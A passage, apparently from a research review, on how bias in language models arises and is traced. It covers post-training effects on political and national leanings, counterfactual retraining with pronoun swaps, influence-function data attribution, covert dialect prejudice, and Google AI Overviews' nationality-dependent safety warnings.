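The evidence suggests that language models acquire their attitudes to countries in post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described disputes between two countries to seven pairs of pretrained and post-trained models and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference for or against China, although Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mostly Chinese. The post-trained version favoured China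 at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region. An auditor who counted pro-Chinese documents in the pretraining corpus would therefore have missed the source of Qwen's preference, unless the pretrained model had leanings that a forced choice does not reveal, which Bladon and Bent cannot rule out.

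*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight chatbots on domestic politics from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The exception was Grok, which averaged −8, not significantly different from zero. xAI does not publish Grok's corpus, but if it resembles the other chatbots' corpora, xAI's later training or instructions must have offset much of what Grok learned from it.

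### What a balanced corpus would mean

A developer who took the counts at face value could equalize the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. In the Dolma 3 sample, this would mean deleting 44% of the left-leaning documents, or less than 2% of all documents.

Equal totals would not balance each issue, though. Suppose someone equalised the totals in RefinedWeb by deleting left-leaning documents at random, and every left-wing stance in the table comes from a left-leaning document. The corpus would still favour environmental protection, with a stance of 0.26. On law and order it would move from −0.13 to 0.27, and on migration from −0.09 to 0.31, so it would lean right on both. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide what counts as an issue and then balance each one separately.

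The developer would also need a neutral point, and the study uses two standards. Its instructions to the classifier define left and right by the viewpoints of American Democrats and Republicans, but its questions for the models come from elections in Europe, where many conservatives support public health insurance. Other possible standards include voters' opinions, which differ by country and change over time, and the weight of evidence on each question. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong forum post, objects to a newspaper's test that scored scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning. The post argues that ample evidence shows tariffs do harm, and that most Republicans used to cite it. A developer who added pro-tariff documents until the left and right counts matched would be balancing the parties' positions in one particular year, perhaps at the expense of accuracy.

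This is roughly why Ceron and colleagues write about "stance" and not "bias". They use "stance" to mean a consistent opinion that a test can detect, whereas people tend to hear "bias" as a fault that somebody ought to correct. They want developers to document the make-up of their corpora so that others can judge it. They do not recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, because they consider true political neutrality impossible and note that giving every opinion an equal chance would include opinions that defend Nazism. Their position is sensible, but it gives little guidance to a developer who wants to change a model's politics.

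Developers who count documents should not assume that each one has the same influence. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat used only 200 slanted answers to dry economics questions to shift a model's views on topics far beyond economics. Removing political text may not prevent bias either. Communications of the ACM reports that Fulay and colleagues audited collections of factual and scientific statements and removed the little explicitly political content they found before training reward models on them. The models still gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

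A more promising approach estimates how the data will change a particular model instead of counting labels. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels ran Olmo 3's preference data through the model and recorded how its internal activations differed between answers. From these differences alone, without any training, they predicted which of the model's values would change most during preference training. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.74. The result covers only one training stage of one model, and the method requires access to the weights as well as the documents.

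## Changing the training text and retraining, and tracing outputs to documents

The previous section described a correlation between left-leaning corpora and left-leaning models, but this doesn't show that the text caused the models' leanings. Researchers can test whether it did by changing the text, training again and comparing the two models. Data attribution is an alternative that takes less computation. It uses a finished model to estimate which training documents contributed to a given output.

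### From correlation to intervention

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' preference for stereotypes correlates with word associations in their training text. The researchers used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which pair stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones. For each pair, they measured how strongly the words in each sentence are associated in the training corpus, and compared the difference with the model's preference between the sentences. They tested saved checkpoints of two open models with a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The untrained models showed no positive correlation, but from step 2,000 of pretraining onwards it was consistently significant, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in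 the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, and mostly remained after post-training.

This is what one would expect if models learn stereotypes from words that occur together, but other explanations fit too. Suppose that pages pairing "nurse" with "she" also tend to describe nurses as gentle or motherly. A count of pronouns would then match the model's bias even if the descriptions did all the work, and a developer who changed the pronouns would find the bias still there. To separate the two, someone has to change the pronouns and leave the descriptions alone. If b(D) is the bias of a model trained on corpus D, and D′ is the same corpus with one property altered, the effect of that property is

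b(D′) − b(D).

The reporters in Rotterdam used the same logic when they changed only the gender field in welfare records. They could get a new score immediately because they altered the model's input, whereas altering the training text requires retraining the model for every comparison.

Two training runs can also differ by chance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The overall share of pairs on which a model preferred the stereotype varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. But CrowS-Pairs scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44 points. An auditor who compared one model trained before a change to the data with one trained after it could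 easily mistake a chance difference for the effect of the change.

The same caution applies to the study's comparison of 25 pretraining corpora. Removing Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to 50%, which indicates no preference, on both benchmarks. Race scores moved in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a filter's effect depends on the corpus and the type of bias. They may well be right, but they tested only one trained model per corpus. If scores vary by chance as much here as in the smaller Pythia models, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.21 × √2 = 1.7 points. A change of 1.85 points would then be unremarkable, and even 3.70 would be only moderately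 strong evidence of an effect.

Removing a whole source such as Reddit also changes several properties of the training text at once, because Reddit differs from the rest of a corpus in its topics, dialects and tone as well as its stereotypes. Researchers need to make smaller changes to learn which property matters.

### Rewriting a short stretch of training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a general method for this. It needs a model whose developer has published checkpoints, the training text in its original order, and the optimiser state, which is the training program's running record of its recent adjustments. With these, researchers can return to a checkpoint and repeat the next stretch of pretraining with some of the text altered. The method has three stages:

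1. Select test items on which the model shows the behaviour at a particular checkpoint.
2. Match documents to those items, by looking in the text just before that checkpoint for documents that might have contributed to the behaviour.
3. Alter the matched documents, go back to the previous checkpoint, and train over the altered text.

Researchers alter a property of the training text and retrain the model, keeping the documents otherwise the same, in the same order, and with the same learning rate. They then compare the resulting checkpoint with one trained on the unaltered text. If the behaviour changes by more than it varies between repeated runs, the altered property counts as a cause, even if there are other causes and the behaviour does not disappear.

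Nadkarni and colleagues used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2. The published checkpoints were too far apart for their purposes, so they retrained the smaller model from scratch for 10,000 steps and saved a copy every 500. They found that repeating a stretch of training with the same starting weights and the same text did not produce exactly the same model. They attribute this to small irregularities when many processors share the work, so they ran every version several times.

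One of their three case studies concerns gender. It uses WinoBias, a test with 783 pairs of sentences in which each sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun. An example is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The other sentence in a pair is identical except that the pronoun has the other gender. The model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to, and the sentence's meaning determines the right answer. One version of the pair is stereotypical, meaning that the pronoun matches the majority gender of the profession in US labour statistics, and the other is anti-stereotypical. The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy:

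bias = accuracy on stereotypical sentences − accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences.

A model that understood the sentences and ignored stereotypes would score zero.

The researchers selected pairs in which the model answered the stereotypical sentence correctly and the anti-stereotypical one wrongly. They then searched the preceding training text for documents that mentioned the professions in these pairs. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in documents about male-majority professions, and did the reverse in a separate experiment on female-majority professions. They used a grammar program to resolve ambiguous cases, such as whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". They trained the smaller model from step 5,500 to 6,000 and the larger one from step 2,000 to 2,150, with three runs for each condition.

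| Professions | Model | Selected sentence pairs | Documents altered | Tokens altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-majority | 1 billion weights | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| Male-majority | 7 billion weights | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| Female-majority | 1 billion weights | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Female-majority | 7 billion weights | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Swapping the pronouns reduced the bias in all four cases. Nadkarni and colleagues plot the reductions but don't give exact figures. They report that the smaller model started out more biased and improved more.

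Because of how the researchers chose the pairs, the bias on them was 100 percentage points at the original checkpoint. Some of those answers must have been near-ties that would come out differently in any new run, so the bias would probably fall a little even after retraining on unaltered text. The swapped pronouns therefore need to be compared with unaltered retraining, and the bias fell further with the swapped pronouns. The results for the larger model are less precise, since with 18 pairs a single changed answer moves the accuracy by almost 6 points.

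This is strong evidence that pronouns in documents about a profession contribute to gender bias, especially since the researchers altered less than 1% of the tokens. However, the program swapped every pronoun of the relevant gender in a matching document, whoever it referred to, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sentences about a nurse or a developer. The result also comes from very early in training. By Yahia and colleagues' figures, the smaller OLMo 2 trained for about 1.9 million steps, so step 6,000 is only 0.3% of the way through. Ordinary text later in training might restore the bias, and nobody continued the altered runs long enough to find out.

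### What the matched documents leave unexplained

Nadkarni and colleagues stress that current methods of finding relevant documents do not fully explain a model's abilities and biases. Their swaps reduced gender bias but did not account for all of it. The shortfall is clearer in their other case studies, which concern factual knowledge, because it is much easier to say what a document relevant to a fact would contain.

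One of these tested facts that relate two things, such as Paris being the capital of France. The researchers chose facts that the model had learned by a certain checkpoint and replaced every document in the preceding stretch that mentioned both things. The model learned fewer of the facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either thing, which was 17% to 44% of all documents in the stretch.

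The model could have learned what it still knew about these facts from earlier text or by combining several documents, such as a page about Paris and a page about the French government. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the replaced documents were specifically connected to the facts in question.

Exam questions often contain no pair of names to look for, so the researchers used two search methods to find related documents. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words, and the second method uses a neural network to compare meanings. On a set of science questions that the smaller model had learned, replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highest cut accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. Replacing those that the neural method ranked highest cut it to 59.4%. Guessing would give about 25%. GPT-5 rated between 10% and 61% of sampled matches as containing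 enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and the search method.

An auditor would find it harder to trace a prejudice to its source than a fact. One can check whether a page gives the capital of France, but there is no comparable check for whether a page taught a model to associate nursing with women. If removing the suspected documents and retraining the model leaves the bias unchanged, those documents may still be capable of causing it, because another set may be enough to produce the same bias on its own.

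### The pronoun experiment on Pythia

The gender study builds on an earlier one in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. *Pythia* argues that keeping the text and its order the same is necessary for isolating a cause, because two different corpora differ in too many ways and even document order may affect a model's bias.

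They restarted four of the models from a point 21 billion tokens, or 7%, before the end of pretraining. They changed the masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, whatever the document was about, and finished the training. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also did this with the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

| Weights | Share of training repeated with feminine pronouns | Effect on WinoBias |
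|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 7% | Fewer stereotypical answers |
| 410 million | 7% | Fewer stereotypical answers |
| 1.4 billion | 7%, and separately 21% | Fewer stereotypical answers in both |
| 6.9 billion | 7% | From a stereotypical to an anti-stereotypical lean |

On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for gender stereotypes also fell at every model size. It fell most in the larger models, which had been more biased at the start. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the correlations in their text more thoroughly, so they respond more strongly to both the original and the altered pronouns. The CrowS-Pairs scores moved irregularly during training, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected real changes in the models or an unreliable test.

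Nadkarni and colleagues saw the larger effect in their smaller model, but the two experiments do not really conflict, because their two models differed in more than size. The smaller OLMo 2 had trained for more steps than the larger one before the altered text was introduced, repeated more steps with that text, and had a larger share of its tokens changed.

The Pythia version of WinoBias is harder to interpret. The model had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace a profession in the sentence, and its score was the share of stereotypical choices, with 0.5 representing no bias. If the test contained equal numbers of male-majority and female-majority professions, a model that always answered "her" would also score 0.5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a general preference for feminine pronouns, which the model could have learned from billions of tokens with hardly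 any masculine ones. The anti-stereotypical result for the largest model is harder to explain this way. Nadkarni and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by asking the model to choose a profession instead of a pronoun.

The experiment is also close to a practical way to correct bias. Repeating 7% of pretraining takes much less compute than starting again, and the altered text barely affected the models' ability to predict the last word of a passage. The bias fell, as the researchers expected, but the largest model became biased in the opposite direction, so a developer would need to test how much text to change. A developer would presumably also want a gentler edit, since replacing every "he" makes many biographies inaccurate.

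### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

These interventions begin with a hypothesis about the training text, for example about its pronouns or its material from Reddit, whereas data attribution starts from an output and ranks the training documents by how much they contributed to it. The standard measure of a document's contribution is its leave-one-out effect, which is how much the probability of the output changes when the model is retrained from scratch without that document. Measuring this for every document would take one training run per document, and a corpus can contain billions of documents.

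Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from a branch of statistics concerned with how sensitive an estimate is to individual observations, and researchers began applying them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training document z on an output z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

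L(z) is the model's loss on the document and L(z′) its loss on the output, so a lower L(z′) means that the model assigns the output a higher probability. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. The formula estimates how the weights would move if the document were missing from the training data and how that movement would affect the output. Dividing I by the number of training documents gives the predicted change in the output's loss after removing z. A positive value means that the document made the output more probable.

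The earlier nurse example, with 800 "she" passages and 200 "he" passages, is small enough to work through. If the probability q of "she" is the model's only weight, training sets it to 0.8. At q = 0.8, the loss on a "she" passage, −ln q, has a gradient of −1/0.8 = −1.25, and the loss on a "he" passage, −ln(1 − q), has a gradient of 1/0.2 = 5. The curvature H of the average loss is 0.8/0.8² + 0.2/0.2² = 6.25.

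We explain the output "she" by comparing its gradient, −1.25, with the gradient of each passage. The influence is (−1.25 × −1.25)/6.25 = 0.25 for a "she" passage and (−1.25 × 5)/6.25 = −1 for a "he" passage. Dividing these by 1,000, the number of passages, gives the predictions below, which we can check because this model is easy to retrain.

| Passages removed | Predicted change in the loss on "she" | Actual change |
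|---|---|---|
| One with "she" | +0.00025 | +0.00025 |
| One with "he" | −0.00100 | −0.00100 |
| 600 with "she", leaving 200 of each | +0.15 | +0.47 |

The formula is excellent for single passages. But all 800 "she" passages get the same tiny score, so the ranking doesn't single out any of them. Adding up the scores also badly underestimates the effect of balancing the pronouns, which is the correction an auditor would probably propose. This is because the formula assumes a very small change, and balancing the pronouns means removing 60% of the passages.

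Brunet and colleagues had applied the idea in 2019 to bias in word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. They used influence functions to estimate how removing particular documents would change the bias. Biderman and colleagues mention this approach as a promising use of the detailed records of Pythia's training.

The calculation is much harder for language models. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest method ignores H and just compares gradients. K-FAC, a more faithful approximation, breaks H into smaller blocks that a computer can handle, and TrackStar uses compressed gradients. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens. For real networks, the score is therefore better at estimating how the trained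 model would respond if a document were given slightly more weight than at predicting the result of retraining without that document.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the output instead. They briefly train one copy of the model to make the output more probable and another to make it less probable. They compare the two copies' losses on each training passage, on the assumption that the passages most affected by this training also influenced the output most. This avoids calculating a gradient for every passage. But they rank passages by the size of the difference and ignore its sign, so a passage that made the output less likely can rank near the top.

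To check their method, Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small model on literary texts without the passages that the method ranked highest, removing up to 0.6% of the training set. The loss on the chosen outputs rose more than when they removed passages selected by three other methods, including BM25 and TrackStar. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four outputs.

### Testing attribution against retraining

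Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test. They removed all the training sentences they could find with a given property, trained a second model without them, and kept only the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the second model did not. The removed sentences must have contributed to the full model's correct answers, so a good attribution method should rank them highly. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

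Success depended heavily on the property. For one grammatical pattern, the use of "there are" with words such as "few", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, whereas BM25 found them perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the question in some way. In the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected.

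Those sentences are not necessarily mistakes. The model trained on all of Wikipedia correctly answered about 660 of the questions about facts with reasonable support in the corpus. The model trained without the matching sentences still answered about 400 of those correctly. Some relevant sentences may have escaped the filter, but the models probably also relied on general tendencies, such as which answers are common.

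Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied text that influences how a model learns a pattern without containing that pattern. They scored 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained models from scratch without these sentences, and others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

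Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern and in all five versions of the model. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range from 3 to 44. Removing the sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by only 0.3, so the method had not just picked sentences that are useful for learning English. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that BM25 selected and, for the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, more than removing 60,000 direct examples.

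This is good evidence that influence functions can identify groups of sentences that matter, but it also suggests that the source of a bias may be hard to find by reading. If stereotypes work in the same way, much of the text that leads a model to stereotype nurses may not mention nurses, and an auditor who read the highest-ranked documents might dismiss them as errors. Dai and colleagues add that their experiment does not show that the scores predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

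Different attribution methods also give different results. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods fall into four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate network's representation of the text, or shared words. For random pairs of training documents, the researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families it rarely exceeded 65%, and full rankings from gradients and from text representations were almost uncorrelated.

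The study covers further training on examples rather than pretraining, and it measures agreement between methods without establishing which is right. Still, an auditor and a developer could use respectable methods from different families and trace the same answer to different documents. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the desired claim. Results for a single method also vary between studies. In a test by Sindlinger and colleagues, TrackStar was the best of three influence methods at finding facts. Berdoz and colleagues found it little better than choosing passages at random on Wikipedia text, but they used a simplified version and measured effects on the output instead of the presence of a fact.

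None of these evaluations traced a racist or sexist answer. Grammar is a reasonable substitute in one respect, because the grammar tests, like CrowS-Pairs, measure which of two nearly identical sentences a model prefers. But a grammatical rule has a right answer and examples that a program can recognise. If the target were a prejudice, researchers would struggle to assemble the documents that the method should find.

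### The cost of checking, and who can pay it

Retraining is the only convincing check on an attribution, but it takes a lot of computation even for tiny models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with 67 million weights each, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI processor). Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to both the number of weights and the amount of text. Repeating Dai and colleagues' check with models of 7 billion weights would therefore take about 100 times as much computation on the same text, and models of that size normally train on far more text.

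The developer of a large model has the checkpoints, the optimiser state and the order of the documents, so it could still repeat a short stretch of training with altered text rather than the whole run. It could test a suspected cause at several points in pretraining, with repeated runs on the original text to measure the noise. It could also experiment on small models first. Dai and colleagues cite research finding that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways, although other work suggests that larger models depend less on documents that share words with the output. If an edit worked, the developer could apply it to the last few percent of pretraining, as in the Pythia experiment, and then test the finished assistant.

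Outsiders can do the same only with unusually open models and access to a supercomputer. Nadkarni and colleagues used OLMo 2, which comes with everything the method requires, and a US programme that provides researchers with computing resources supported their work. An auditor who has a model's weights but not its corpus can calculate the gradient of a biased answer, but has no documents to compare it with. If auditors have the corpus but no computing power, they can search it for similar text, though the retraining experiments show that this is likely to find only part of the cause.

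With a closed chatbot, an outside auditor has to run even that search on a corpus from someone other than the developer. The auditor could ask the developer to run an intervention and report the results, as Amsterdam's staff ran the journalists' tests on welfare records. The auditor would have to trust the developer's figures, so they should at least insist on settling the test items, the attribution method and the number of runs before anyone sees a result.

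## Prejudice about dialect and nationality: found by testing outputs

Anyone who can query a model can test how it treats different people, whereas data attribution requires a corpus, the weights and a lot of computing power. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models the same remarks in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and compared the models' predictions about the speaker.

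### The same remark in two dialects

The method comes from sociolinguistics. In the classic version, described in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024), a bilingual person reads a text aloud in French and in English, and listeners describe the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets. One pair of texts included "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

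The researchers put each text t into a prompt v, such as "a person who says t tends to be", and recorded the probability that the next word was x, for example "lazy". For two texts with the same meaning, the effect of the dialect can be written as

log [P(x | v(t_A)) / P(x | v(t_S))],

where t_A is the text in African American English and t_S is the text in standard English. The result is zero if the dialect makes no difference. If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the first text and 0.2% after the second, the result would be log 1.5, or about 0.41.

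Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets with translations into standard English. They also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar overall.

The adjectives came from studies that since 1933 have asked American students to choose typical traits of ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English matched the students' answers from 1933 most closely and those from 2012 hardly better than chance. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

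The dialect also affected decisions. When the researchers asked the models to match speakers to occupations, the models linked African American English least with jobs that require a degree, such as professor or economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier or guard. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

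A real court or employer would give the model more information, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in practice. But they are good causal evidence that the dialect itself matters, at least for the translated pairs. Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. Features of African American English such as "ain't" or "finna" were each enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of them evoked the stereotypes more strongly.

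The newest model in the study was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages are a poor guide to the assistants people use in 2026.

### Polite answers and preference training

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the models produced only positive leading adjectives, such as "brilliant", but in the dialect test they produced only negative ones. To see whether post-training had caused this gap, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained on human preference judgements, with GPT-3.5, which it had. Favourability in the table runs from −2 to 2.

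| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability when asked directly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability in the dialect test | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of stereotypes when asked directly | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of stereotypes in the dialect test | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Only the direct answers changed significantly. The gap in favourability between direct answers and the dialect test grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points, mostly because the direct answers became more polite. According to Stanford HAI's article, models became more covertly racist as they became less overtly racist. The table doesn't really support this for preference training, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.19 could easily be chance in a test with nine prompts.

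The claim is better supported for model size. Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and showed less prejudice when asked about African Americans directly, but they showed more prejudice in the dialect test. The versions of GPT-2 compared differed in size but had the same training data, as did the versions of RoBERTa and of T5. An auditor could not have learned from the data that the larger versions would show more prejudice in the dialect test.

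The way preference training works helps explain why it can miss this kind of bias. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices. In the standard method, post-training then moves the assistant towards

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, p₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward model's score, and β controls how far the assistant can move from p₀. Unequal treatment of dialects is a difference between answers to two different prompts, and raters never make that comparison. Each answer may look acceptable to them. Hofmann and colleagues note that common preference datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

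A reward model can also add its own bias. If the scores of two answers differ by Δr, the formula multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(Δr / β). With β = 0.1, scoring a stereotyped answer 0.05 higher than its alternative multiplies its odds against that alternative by about 1.65. The preference for gender stereotypes in most of the reward models discussed earlier is therefore a reason for concern, although that study did not test assistants trained with them. There is more direct evidence for attitudes to countries, where post-training usually moved models towards the developer's own country or region.

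### What a reader of the corpus would have expected

Hofmann and colleagues think the dialect prejudice comes from pretraining text, which includes mocking imitations of African American English. An auditor who had read C4's examples of the dialect could have suspected a problem, because annotators later judged that many of these examples reinforced stereotypes.

But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 praised African Americans when asked about them. The same auditor would probably have expected insults, because the web also contains plenty of open racism. The researchers' explanation is that developers know about overt racism and remove it with filters and preference training, but do nothing comparable about covert racism. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on altered text.

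Research on people would have been a better guide to the models' bias than the training corpus. Earlier experiments had found that landlords discriminate against callers who sound Black, and that listeners find an alibi less believable when it is spoken in African American English. Someone who knew this work could have predicted the direction of the models' bias and, more importantly, would have known to test for it.

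### Google's warnings about being alone with someone

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, gave very different advice about being alone with people depending on their group. Tangermann and Christian (2026) reproduced the problem on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, an article for the news site Futurism. The search "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if the user felt unsafe. A similar search about an Indian also produced advice to leave the area.

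Other people soon tried their own versions. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) reports getting a harmful answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) reports a test by the German broadcaster DW that also found different answers for Indians and other nationalities. In France, the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video on 23 August comparing two searches. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the search about an Italian returned advice to enjoy the man's charm while trusting one's intuition, and the search about an Algerian returned police numbers in case the user felt in danger.

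Google replied on X on 20 August that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be". Hajdari (2026) quotes this statement in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, a Euronews report, and adds that, according to Google, the answers depend on the exact search and the problem is not specific to one group. Drecksler (2026) gives a more detailed explanation, known only at second hand, in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews that told users to call 911*, a summary in an e-commerce newsletter. He reports that Google told Futurism the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

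This may explain why warnings appeared at all, but it can't explain why they depended on nationality, since all of these searches contained the word "alone". There are at least three places where the difference could have arisen:

- A safety classifier may have scored the whole search. Like the toxicity classifiers described earlier, it could have learned to treat the names of some groups as signs of danger.
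- The search may have retrieved crime reports for one nationality and jokes about tea for another. Google blamed a website for a different race-based answer that summer, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response*.
- The language model may have associated some nationalities with danger, whatever the classifier and the retrieved pages contributed.

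Hajdari reports that a search about a Haitian returned an answer that origin makes no difference. Drecksler reports that a search about someone from the American city of Virginia Beach still triggered the warning after Google had begun to fix the problem. The warning may therefore have been the default answer, and nationalities with a well-known harmless cliché, such as the British and their tea, may have been exceptions. If this guess is right, looking for hostile text about Africans would have missed part of the cause.

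Google could distinguish these explanations fairly easily. Its engineers could keep the retrieved pages fixed and change only the nationality in the search, then keep the search fixed and swap the pages. They could also run the safety classifier by itself. Outsiders control only the search, so they can show the unequal treatment but not which part of the system produced it.

Even demonstrating such a difference takes some care. Mitra notes that answers probably vary with the user, the place and the time, and that Google may choose among possible answers at random. If every group had a 50% chance of triggering a warning, a user who searched once for each of two nationalities would have a one-in-four chance of getting a warning about the second only, and could post a convincing pair of screenshots. With ten searches for each, the chance of ten warnings for the second and none for the first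 would be about one in a million. Many people found differences in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the case as a whole, but the individual screenshots don't reliably show how often the warnings appeared.

Saliou extended the test to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three tended to favour the Western nationalities tested and to treat several African ones less favourably, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Because the three companies write their own application code, this ranking seems more likely to come from shared features of the training text than from a fault in Google's code. However, Hajdari notes that only Gemini responded directly to the statement "I'm alone with…", while the other two had to be asked a question.

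An engineer who read a rule that treated "alone" as a sign of danger would have expected too many warnings for everyone. Someone who studied the corpus might have guessed which nationalities would be treated worse, much as the audit of C4 found fewer positive words near "Arab" than near "Jewish". But probably neither would have predicted that an ordinary statement about a person's nationality would produce the phone number for the police.

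It is also unclear how well Google's correction worked. Drecksler reports that searches about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted the company, yet the French video appeared on 23 August. Either the video showed older answers or the first changes had not reached French searches. By 26 August, journalists who repeated the prompts got generic replies or requests for more context. On 2 October, however, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported the same kind of difference again. Its headline translates as "With a Belarusian, relax; with an Avar, look for the police" (Avars are a people from the North Caucasus). Life.ru receives Russian state funding, and a single report is weak evidence, but a correction aimed at particular wordings or languages would probably leave gaps like this.

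Kalluri had described this pattern to Stanford HAI two years earlier, saying that AI companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and had improved on the problems critics had already pointed out.

### Nearly two billion data points

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) avoid the problem of isolated screenshots with a much larger test, described in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories into about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks. They ran the sentences through 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the instructions, and collected 1.9 billion data points.

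Each sentence contains enough information to determine the right answer, whoever it is about. In one example, a country announces an ambitious plan but its funding claims collapse when its partners try to verify them. The model should classify the country as not credible whether it is Sweden or Algeria. For entity e and sentence j, the researchers first calculated

s(e, j) = Σ_l w_l · P(l | j, e),

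where l is a possible label, w_l is its value (higher for desirable labels) and P is the probability the model gives to it. They then compared the result with those for all other entities of the same type:

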